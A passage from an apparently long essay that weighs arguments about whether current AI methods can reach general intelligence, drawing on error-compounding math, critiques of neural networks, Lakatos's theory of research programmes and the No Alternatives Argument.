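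The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the assumptions as a question for experiment. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

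The argument can still hold if errors are not independent. Let h_t be the chance that step t ruins the answer when no earlier step has. The probability of success is then (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_n), however the errors depend on one another. If h_t never drops below some fixed e > 0, this product is at most (1 − e)^n and still shrinks towards zero. If the risk falls fast enough as the text goes on, the product levels off above zero. With h_t = 0.1/t², for example, it stays above about 0.84. LeCun's argument therefore needs a minimum risk of fatal error that no amount of context or checking removes.

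There is some evidence against a constant risk of error per token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drew on earlier experiments to argue that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens. They write the probability of success as roughly (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where n is the total number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% risk of error, and the other tokens have almost none, the answer is correct about 82% of the time. How quickly reliability falls with length then depends on how many more key tokens a longer answer needs.

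Dependence can also increase the risk of error, because a model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a simple formula for this effect, in which the risk at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the initial risk and c measures the influence of earlier errors. With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, the risk at step 100 is about 0.27%. The formula shows how errors could compound, but its parameters do not come from data.

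Recovery from errors matters most in practice. LeCun counts a token as an error only if it takes the text outside the set of correct answers, and a wrong step that the model later corrects doesn't do that. The relevant e is therefore the rate of unrecoverable errors, which may be far lower than the rate of mistakes a reader would notice.

A recent experiment gives an idea of how low it can be. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes an agent that worked on a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The agent brainstormed, carried out its ideas and reviewed the result, all without web access. OpenAI had announced a disproof before the experiment, but after releasing the model the agent used. In all eight runs, the agent produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, using an average of 106,700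 reasoning tokens.

With a constant e of 0.01, a run of that length would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁶. Even the repaired rate of 0.0001 would give a probability of only about 0.00002. Eight successes in a row would have even odds only if the error rate were below one in a million. Many of those tokens probably belonged to attempts that the agent abandoned, and the formula doesn't account for the fact that mistakes in those attempts did no harm.

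The experiment used one mathematical problem, and the agent could check its reasoning as it went. A system that runs a business for a year may get no evidence that a decision was a mistake until it is too late to undo it. The experiment still shows that generating text one token at a time doesn't prevent long and accurate work.

The formula also applies to people. A mathematician who made an error on 1% of lines and could never go back to correct it would not finish a long proof either. Any worker with a fixed rate of uncorrectable errors can reliably complete tasks only up to a certain length, and the time-horizon measurements discussed later track how that length has changed for AI. The argument does not establish a limit on how far better training and checking can reduce the error rate.

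### Arguments from the nature of neural networks

Some critics base their case on how neural networks work. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, concludes that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. Bui describes them as static function approximators, each a "sophisticated sponge" that turns inputs into outputs in a fixed way. In Bui's view, intelligence requires a system that can reorganise its own structure, and making a network larger does not give it that ability.

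A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but fixed parts can produce changing behaviour. A phone's processor can run a new app without being rewired. Likewise, a language model that writes notes, runs a program and reads the output can carry out a different procedure at each step. Bui could reply that this is too shallow to count as reorganisation, but would then need to name a task that people can do and such a system cannot, and explain why more training or more notes would never help.

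Bui is also concerned with "genuine understanding", and draws partly on John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook so well that his written answers seem to come from a native speaker. Searle concludes that following rules isn't understanding. Even if he is right, he assumes from the start that the answers are excellent, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, which is what most definitions of AGI are about.

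A weaker version of Bui's claim may well be correct. Systems with fixed weights may need better memory, or some way to keep learning, before they can handle everything people do. Hassabis thinks something similar. But researchers could add those abilities to neural networks, so the weaker claim doesn't imply that neural networks are a dead end.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that no computer of any kind will have general intelligence. They say that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. Their central concept is *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories.

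They illustrate it with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so a group of players should expect to gain 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9. Someone who starts with $100 and has 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about 52 cents, although a few extremely lucky players raise the average over all possible players to more than $13,000.

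Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in this sense, so data about the past are not a fair sample of the situations an AI will meet. Low error on the training data then doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well later. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the model will fail. People have general intelligence even though they also learn from a limited past and act in a changing world, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent it.

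Landgrebe and Smith would answer that people cope through biological processes that no mathematical model can capture. They infer this from the poor record of modelling complex systems, which is evidence about past efforts, not proof. They also assume that a machine would have to reproduce how the human organism works. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling the brain, and other intellectual work may not require it either.

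### Brains, computers and universal networks

The broadest argument on the optimists' side is that brains are physical objects and computers can simulate physical objects. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. According to quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time t according to the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

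where H describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. If a brain is such a system, a suitable computer could reproduce everything it does, including its intelligent behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that using it would require knowing H, the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy. They also argue that simulating one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. This last objection is weak, because a living person is also only one such history, and a simulation that could do what that person does would be generally intelligent.

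The measurement problem they raise is a serious obstacle to copying a brain, but it leaves open whether a computer could in principle be intelligent. The conclusion that one could is modest. Van Rooij and colleagues accept it and still deny that anyone could build such a machine. It also concerns simulated brains, and no company is trying to reach AGI by simulating a brain's 10²⁶ particles.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that evolution, a physical process, produced organisms with human language. If producing such organisms were computationally intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. It is more natural to suppose that the search was tractable. This is a fair reply to claims that no feasible process could produce a mind. But evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms that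 lived or died by their behaviour, so its success doesn't show that training a network on text and practice tasks will work, or that anyone could afford it.

The universal approximation theorems are about neural networks in particular. They go back to proofs by George Cybenko and by Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White around 1989. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights and applies a function σ to the total. The network as a whole computes

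g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

where A, b and C contain the adjustable numbers. As long as σ is continuous and not a polynomial, some network of this form comes within any chosen distance ε of any continuous function f, at every point of a closed and bounded set of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, a large enough network can represent it.

Representing a function is much easier than learning it. A picture of 100 black or white dots has about 10³⁰ possible versions. If a coin toss labels each version "yes" or "no", the theorem guarantees that some network can match every label. But nobody could learn the labels without seeing nearly all the pictures, since each toss reveals nothing about the others. The theorem applies equally to these random labels and to the behaviour of a good doctor. It doesn't limit how many units the network may need or show that training will find the right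 weights. It also assumes a fixed function over a fixed range of inputs, as Landgrebe and Smith point out.

Defenders of language models sometimes use a similar argument from probability. The chain rule factors the probability of any text into next-token probabilities, P(x₁)P(x₂|x₁)P(x₃|x₁,x₂) and so on, so a perfect next-token predictor exists for any distribution of texts, including everything a brilliant scientist might write. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this shows only what such a model can express, not whether training will find that predictor.

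### The ideal agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took another approach in 2007, by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count most. One that needs 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

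Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. AIXI is a precise description of a general intelligence, but no computer can run it, because no program can compute K for every case. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, reviews the further problem that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so any agent can be made to come out as optimal by choosing the right language.

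The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes large pretrained models as approximations to Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses. To predict varied data well, a network has to find regularities in the data, much as AIXI looks for short programs. This gives optimists a reason to think that pretraining pushes networks towards something general.

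The same review describes the gap between these models and the ideal as still large and concludes that it will never reach zero. It also finds that prediction alone is not enough for an agent that has to act. A network doesn't need to be ideal to match people, who aren't ideal either, but the theory doesn't show how close it must get or what getting there would take.

### What a decisive proof would need

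A decisive proof against current methods would have to define general intelligence exactly and describe the tasks a system would face. It would also have to cover everything developers can use, including reinforcement learning, long reasoning, outside tools and continual changes to the training data. It would then have to show that every such system needs more data or computation to succeed than anyone could obtain. Finally, it would have to identify an obstacle that people overcome, because failing at something people also can't do is no evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence. For example, nobody can predict the output of a good cipher without the key.

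A theorem can be correct and still not show that current methods must fail, if it covers too narrow a class of systems. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons, early networks with one layer of adjustable weights, could not compute some very basic functions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. A network with one more layer can do this easily. Similarly, a theorem about a model that writes a single text from start to finish may not apply once the model can review its work and start again.

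A proof of success would need a similar description of the tasks and a guarantee that an affordable training run would produce a system able to handle them. Mathematics alone cannot supply this, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A proof would therefore have to use facts about the problems our world contains and show that the learner's inductive bias suits them.

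Worst-case theorems are especially hard to apply. Assuming P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every version of a problem as the versions grow without limit. It doesn't rule out a method that is fast on almost all the versions people meet, or determine how long any single version takes to solve. One example is the simplex method, which businesses use to plan deliveries and production. Mathematicians have constructed problems with n variables on which it takes about 2^n steps, so 50 variables could require about 10¹⁵ steps. It usually finishes quickly on ordinary problems with thousands of variables, because they look nothing like the constructed ones.

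Most of these arguments are about what current methods can learn from a feasible amount of data. In his 2026 survey, Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical claims that seem to concern something deeper are claims about learnability. He includes LeCun's call for world models, since a large enough network could represent such a model and the question is whether it could learn one from text. He expects that if a human-level language system is possible, someone will probably demonstrate one before anyone proves it possible.

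## Judging a research programme before its results are in

Without a proof or a linking theory, people can judge current AI approaches by their record so far. The best-known account of how to judge unfinished science comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a philosopher at the London School of Economics. His colleague Karl Popper had argued that scientists should reject a theory once observations refute it. Lakatos replied that good scientists often keep such theories and are often right to do so.

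The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth travels round the sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly against more distant ones during the year. Nobody could detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory and long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

### The hard core and the protective belt

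Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories built on the same core assumptions, which he called its *hard core*. The hard core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. To predict what they will see in the night sky, astronomers must also assume where the planets are, how heavy they are and how the atmosphere bends their light. These auxiliary hypotheses form a *protective belt* around the core, and scientists revise them when a prediction fails.

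Let C be the hard core, A the auxiliary hypotheses and O an observation they jointly predict. A failed prediction then supports this argument, which logicians call modus tollens:

1. If C and A are both true, we will observe O.
2. We do not observe O.
3. Therefore, C and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it leaves open whether the mistake is in C or in A. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined a radio telescope that records satellites in the wrong places around a distant star. Astronomers could blame their theory of gravity or the theory of radio waves that the telescope depends on.

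Keeping a programme's core after a failed prediction can turn out to be right or wrong. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and discovered Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers predicted another unseen planet near the sun. No such planet existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

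Lakatos therefore looked at what scientists gain when they revise the belt. A programme is *progressive* if its new versions predict facts that neither earlier versions nor rival programmes led anyone to expect, and if observation confirms some of these predictions. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around 1758, and it did. A programme is *degenerating* if its new predictions keep failing, or if its supporters only explain awkward facts after the event. Lakatos asked only for an occasional confirmed prediction, not for every revision to succeed at once.

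Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can also count as novel if the programme's core was not designed to explain it. Explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit therefore counts in favour of Einstein's general theory of relativity, although astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades.

A programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a rough plan for developing it. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun, which he knew was unrealistic. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave them size and let them pull on one another. He could foresee most of these steps before he looked closely at the data. A planned revision is more impressive than one scientists invent to escape a particular failure.

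### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and close friend of Lakatos, doubted that the account could guide anyone. His objection, made in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, starts from the point, which Lakatos accepted, that a degenerating programme can recover.

If scientists had to drop a programme after ten years of degeneration, they would abandon any programme that would have recovered in the eleventh. Lakatos had criticised Popper's rule for the same fault, that it would have rejected good theories too early. A longer limit has the same problem: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" But without a limit, scientists can stay with a degenerating programme forever and never break the rule. Feyerabend concluded that a standard with no time limit is only a "verbal ornament".

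Lakatos answered that he was appraising research programmes, not advising scientists on which to pursue. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as she was honest with herself about its poor record and the risk she was taking.

He added, however, that journal editors should reject most papers from such programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund the programmes. This brings back the first half of the dilemma, because a lack of money can end a programme as easily as a prohibition can. Feyerabend makes this complaint in an imaginary dialogue that Motterlini, in *For and Against Method*, built from the two men's writings.

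Alan Musgrave, who had worked with Lakatos, tried to repair the account in 1976. He held that a theory of scientific method should give advice as well as appraisals. The reply *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* (1978) questions the premises of his argument but doesn't accept the opposite view either. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos suggests that the advice could be addressed to the scientific community, which should give most, but not all, of its resources to the more progressive programme.

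This version avoids the worst of both outcomes by continuing to fund a struggling programme on a smaller budget. It doesn't specify how small that budget should be, and it assumes that past progress is a guide to future progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Musgrave co-wrote, revised in June 2026, still calls an answer to Feyerabend "very much, an open problem".

### Two reversals

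In 1974 Peter Urbach, a student of Lakatos, applied the method to a dispute about intelligence tests. One programme attributed differences in average IQ between groups to environment, and the other to heredity. Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported massive rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next in 14 countries. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so genetic differences could not explain the gap. The discovery showed that environments alone can produce large differences between groups, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it put the environmental programme in the lead. Urbach may have described the record correctly as it stood in 1974, but he could not take into account a discovery that had not yet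 been made.

Neural networks took longer to succeed. Most researchers and funders gave up on the approach after Minsky and Papert published their theorems about one-layer networks in 1969, although the two men had offered only a judgement, not a proof, about networks with more layers. Interest returned in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a practical way to train several layers, and then faded again. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks have dominated AI research since then.

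Over these 43 years, researchers kept the core idea that networks can learn what they need by adjusting their weights, but changed almost everything around it, including the number of layers, the training method and the hardware. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) observes that when deep learning fails, its supporters may blame a lack of data or computing power, much as Lakatos's scientists blame the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around their core idea. In the 1990s this explanation would have sounded like an excuse. Researchers could test it once they had a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips, and it turned out to be largely correct.

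Both examples show that a verdict of degeneration can be wrong, but not how often. People remember neural networks because they recovered, and have mostly forgotten the programmes that didn't. A sceptic about scaling can fairly cite the revival as a reason to keep funding unfashionable ideas, but it doesn't make any particular one likely to succeed.

### Scaling as a research programme

The hard core of scaling, in its ambitious form, is the claim that current approaches are enough for general intelligence. Like Newton's laws, this claim predicts little by itself. If a model disappoints, its developers can always suppose that it needed more computation or better data.

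The belt contains more specific hypotheses. For example, developers assume that a lower prediction loss brings more useful abilities, that they can find enough good data, and that they know how to divide computation between a larger model and more text. They have revised some of these assumptions without changing the core. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised spending most additional computation on larger models. Two years later a team at DeepMind concluded that this left models trained on too little text, and predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better for the same computation. They trained one with 70 billion weights, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed their earlier model with 280 billion. This revision was progressive in Lakatos's sense because it produced a new prediction that came true.

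Supporters of scaling expected one network trained to continue text to pick up many skills that nobody had taught it separately, such as translating, summarising and writing programs. This was the programme's most important novel prediction, apart from forecasts of the loss itself, which a later section examines. Researchers who built a separate system for each task had little reason to expect this result, so the prediction's success counts strongly in favour of scaling.

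New benchmark records now count much less in the programme's favour. Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if rivals did not make it too, and Sarma and colleagues found that both supporters and critics of scaling expect scores to keep rising. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which judges neural-network models of the brain by Lakatos's method, treats repeated confirmation of very similar ideas as a symptom of degeneration. To strengthen their case much further, supporters of scaling need systems that succeed where critics expect them to fail, for instance at unfamiliar physical tasks.

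Lakatos wrote about theories that aim at truth, while AI companies are trying to build something, so his method has to be adapted to count new abilities instead of new facts. Anta (2025), in *Intellectual inflation*, also finds Lakatos's focus on theories and predictions too narrow, because explanations and better models can be progress too. Anta warns that a field can gain papers, researchers and funding without producing much more knowledge. Investment in AI therefore can't substitute for a record of confirmed predictions.

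### Reinforcement learning as progress or rescue

In the early 2020s, scaling mostly meant larger pretraining runs. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning and into longer reasoning when models are used. Supporters and critics describe this change differently.

Supporters can argue that having models use more computation before answering followed from the programme's core. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a model that tries several approaches before answering is doing a kind of search. Amodei dates his own version of the idea, which includes training objectives other than text prediction, to 2017. On this reading, developers were following a positive heuristic of looking for another use of computation that still brings steady gains when one becomes expensive.

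Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a claim that fits this reading. *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?* quotes him as saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and running a model includes any longer reasoning it does. The claim adds little support because Altman wrote it in 2025, after OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, so it was not a prediction.

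Critics can argue that pretraining ran into trouble and that reinforcement learning made up for its shortcomings. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling laws make it intractable to raise language models to the reliability that science needs. If errors fall as C^(−0.1), for example, where C is computation, cutting them to a tenth takes 10 billion times as much computation. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Sutskever's view that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025. Critics can conclude that supporters first claimed that bigger models would be enough, then widened the claim when they weren't.

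By Lakatos's test, a change made to rescue a research programme is progressive if it leads to new predictions that are then confirmed. This change led to the prediction that accuracy in mathematics and programming would keep rising as models practised more and reasoned for longer. Accuracy did keep rising, and the long, correct disproofs of the unit distance conjecture are a striking example. The change was therefore progressive in these fields, even though disappointment with pretraining prompted it.

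It is less clear which core deserves the credit. If the core was that pretraining alone would be enough, developers have abandoned it and started a successor programme, but if it was that learning and search improve with computation, they have changed only the protective belt around it. Lakatos makes the choice too easy, because he allowed historians to describe a programme with hindsight. He would include electron spin in Niels Bohr's 1913 programme for the atom, although Bohr may not have thought of it then. Anyone judging an unfinished programme should instead credit its supporters only with what they wrote down before the results came in.

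The critics' narrower objection is that reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the answer. If developers must build a new practice environment for every kind of work, each one will be another ad hoc addition to the protective belt. But if practice on checkable tasks also makes models much better at work that no computer can check, that would confirm a prediction many critics reject.

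### The rival programmes

LeCun's world-model programme deserves the same scrutiny. Its core claim is that general intelligence requires world models. Its auxiliary hypotheses concern what a machine should watch, how much detail it should predict and how it should plan. Its boldest prediction is that systems built this way will learn new physical skills from far less experience than today's models need.

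This has some early support. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, a model trained mainly on video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. This is a modest success, still far from a robot that can learn most household jobs.

LeCun's side has also made a failed prediction. His argument about accumulating errors implied that very long outputs would almost always go wrong, and the unit distance experiment counts against that. He can give up the claim about errors and keep the core of his programme, as supporters of scaling do when one of their auxiliary hypotheses fails. He now explains the success of language models in mathematics by saying that its sequences are predictable. This explanation adds to his programme's record only if he gave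 it before the successes.

Neuro-symbolic researchers combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. Their core assumption is that general intelligence needs both, and they predict that combined systems will generalise more reliably from fewer examples. One success was DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024. A language model suggested extra lines and points to draw, and a rule-based program deduced the consequences.

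Supporters of scaling can claim similar successes, because today's language models also write programs and run them. If tools belong to scaling's protective belt, the success of such a system confirms scaling. If the program does work that no network could learn to do reliably, that success confirms the neuro-symbolic core. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by removing the tool and checking whether further training restores the lost performance.

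Scaling has by far the best record of the three, at least in work with text and code. Its rivals have had much less money and computation, so their thin record is weak evidence that they are degenerating. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) proposes a third category, "stagnant", beside progressive and degenerating. Even that label would be premature for laboratories only a year or two old. Once the laboratories are older, the programmes' supporters should be able to point to further predictions that came true.

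### Why a good record does not guarantee success

Lakatos saw that his method, like Popper's, could identify which research programme was doing better but couldn't show that doing better brings anyone closer to the truth. He wanted to add an inductive principle, the assumption that confirmed novel predictions are a sign of approaching truth. He compared such predictions to the birds above Columbus's ship, which suggested that land was near. He admitted that nobody could prove this principle, and that it was harder to test than Columbus's guess.

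A forecast about AI requires the stronger assumption that progress will continue and that it is heading for general intelligence in particular. Columbus found land, but not the Asia he was looking for. Newton's programme was progressive for two centuries, yet no further work within it would have explained Mercury's orbit.

A programme can also drift from its goal while its members keep solving problems. Lakatos thought this had happened to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. AI research could drift in a similar way if its systems kept improving at tasks with checkable answers but got little better at learning unfamiliar work.

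Someone would therefore need a further premise to get from "scaling is progressive" to "scaling will reach general intelligence", such as "programmes with a record like this usually reach goals like this one". People could test that premise against history, but they would have to choose the comparison cases without knowing how each one ended. They would also have to decide whether general intelligence is more like Neptune, which Newton's followers could find with the theory they had, or Mercury's orbit, which they could not explain without a new theory.

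## Worth pursuing is not the same as shown to be right

People often have good reasons to work on an idea long before they have good reasons to believe it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from *pursuing* it, which means spending time developing and testing it. Lakatos similarly distinguished appraising a research programme from advising scientists to join it. The difference matters for AI because someone can show that current approaches deserve more money without showing that they will reach general intelligence.

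### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Whether an idea is worth pursuing is a separate question from whether it has been shown to be right. Physicists accept Newton's account of the pendulum, but few would spend a career on it. Researchers also keep studying some models they know to be false. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) mentions the economist Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which grossly simplifies real cities but still teaches researchers something.

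Scientists can confuse whether a theory is worth pursuing with whether it has been shown to be right. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, studied disputes in astronomy, geology and biology that seemed to be about which theory was more successful. He found that the two sides often disagreed more about which theory would do better later, or which one addressed more important questions. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, explains the quarrel over string theory in a similar way. Nobody has yet been able to test string theory, a proposed account of all the physical forces, but physicists can think it worth developing without thinking it probably true.

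In May 2024 LeCun advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models, because large companies already dominated that work and a student could add little. This could be good advice even if language models were certain to reach general intelligence, because the advice depends on how much one more person would contribute.

Laudan thought scientists should pursue whichever programme was solving problems fastest. Duerr and Fischer object that a programme may be slow only because few people work on it. General relativity flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated from the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived. By Laudan's rule, it would not have been worth pursuing during those 30 years.

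### Costs, benefits and long shots

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called for an "economy of research". He observed that hypotheses arrive in an overwhelming flood, and that each one costs time, energy and money to test. Duerr and Fischer develop this into a comparison of costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a project has an expected net value of

p × V − C,

where p is its chance of success, V is the value of success and C is the cost. Suppose an unusual approach to AI has a 5% chance of producing something worth $1 trillion and costs $10 billion to try. Its expected net value is $40 billion, so a funder who can afford the loss could reasonably pay for it while expecting it to fail.

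Duerr and Fischer don't think scientists can usually put numbers on the benefits of pursuing an idea or the effort it takes. They list benefits such as explaining more phenomena or connecting separate ones, and they count an idea as easier to pursue if it is simple or lets researchers reuse what they already know. Well-informed, impartial judges have to weigh these considerations against one another, and they may reasonably disagree. A project can also leave useful by-products even if it fails. Some projects, like the search for the Higgs boson, are attractive because they have a no-lose theorem, which means that every outcome would be informative. Scaling looks good by most of these standards. The method is fairly simple, thousands of engineers know it, and companies can sell models that fall well short of general intelligence.

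Diminishing returns are a reason to fund other approaches as well as scaling. Suppose scaling has a 60% chance of reaching general intelligence with its current funding, and another $1 billion would raise this to 61%. The same $1 billion would give a neglected rival a 5% chance. If the two chances are independent, funding the rival raises the probability that at least one approach succeeds to 1 − 0.40 × 0.95, or 62%. The extra money should therefore go to the rival, although scaling is still 12 times as likely to work. The advantage disappears if both approaches would fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of good data.

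The leaders of the American atomic bomb project reasoned roughly this way in 1942. They did not know which method would produce enough bomb material, so they paid for several at once, including plutonium from reactors and two ways of separating uranium. All three contributed to the bombs of 1945.

Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer point out in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that even when several theories deserve a research community's attention, a single scientist may do better to concentrate on one. They also show that a funder can go wrong by ranking projects one at a time. If the best project would use up the whole budget, two slightly less promising ones that fit within it may together be a better choice.

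Šešelja and colleagues define pursuit as rational only in relation to someone's goals, which need not be purely scientific. For example, they note that many people think it is unethical to develop nuclear weapons, but this does not make nuclear physics unworthy of study. Similarly, someone could be convinced that current AI approaches will reach general intelligence and still want companies to stop pursuing them because they think the result would be dangerous.

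### The argument that nothing else has worked

Supporters of scaling often argue that researchers have tried other routes to general intelligence for about 70 years, and that only large neural networks have produced systems that can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. They conclude that scaling is probably the right route.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when reasoning of this kind is valid. They were thinking of theories that scientists cannot test for a long time, such as string theory. They use four variables:

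- T is the claim that a hypothesis agrees with all past and future observations. For AI, T can stand for the claim that current approaches are sufficient for general intelligence.
- F is the observation that researchers have searched hard for an alternative and have not found one.
- Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. For AI, an alternative would be another method that could match what current systems already do.
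- D is the difficulty of finding an alternative, which depends on the problem and on the researchers' skill and equipment.

F supports T indirectly. An unsuccessful search suggests that few alternatives exist, and if few exist, scientists were less likely to have settled on a wrong one. The argument needs five assumptions:

1. (A1) For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the hypothesis is right.
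2. (A2) The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. (A3) A larger number of alternatives never makes an unsuccessful search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. (A4) A larger number of alternatives never makes the hypothesis more likely to be right.
5. (A5) For at least two numbers of alternatives that are both possible, the smaller number makes an unsuccessful search more likely, at some level of difficulty, and also makes the hypothesis more likely to be right.

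Dawid and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the hypothesis is right (P(T | F) > P(T)). They extend the proof to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

With only two possibilities, few alternatives or many, and a fixed level of difficulty, the result comes down to

P(T | F) = P(T) + y₁y₂(t₁ − t₂)(f₁ − f₂) / P(F).

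Here y₁ is the probability that few alternatives exist, and y₂ is the probability that many do. In those two cases, t₁ and t₂ are the probabilities that the hypothesis is right, and f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the search finds nothing.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that current approaches have few alternatives and a 0.7 probability that they have many. Current approaches have a 0.8 chance of success if there are few alternatives and a 0.3 chance if there are many. Before anyone searches for alternatives, the probability of success is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The chance of finding no alternative is 0.95 if there are few and 0.6 if there are many, so the overall probability of finding none is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.705. If a search finds none, the probability that there are few alternatives rises from 0.3 to 0.285 / 0.705, or about 0.40, and the probability of success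 rises from 0.45 to about 0.50.

Now suppose the problem is so hard that researchers would probably find nothing even if many alternatives existed, so the last figure is 0.9 instead of 0.6. The probability of success rises only to about 0.456. An unsuccessful search is then very weak evidence, because researchers would have expected it whether or not there were many alternatives.

### How much the argument supports

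The main objection in Menon's *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) is that proving the probability rises does not show that it rises enough to matter. Dawid and colleagues accept that the theorem does not establish the size of the effect, and add that an unsuccessful search may be stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the hypothesis is right. In the example, if the easier and harder versions of the problem are equally likely at first, the search raises the probability of the harder version from 0.50 to about 0.56, but raises the probability of success only from 0.45 to about 0.48.

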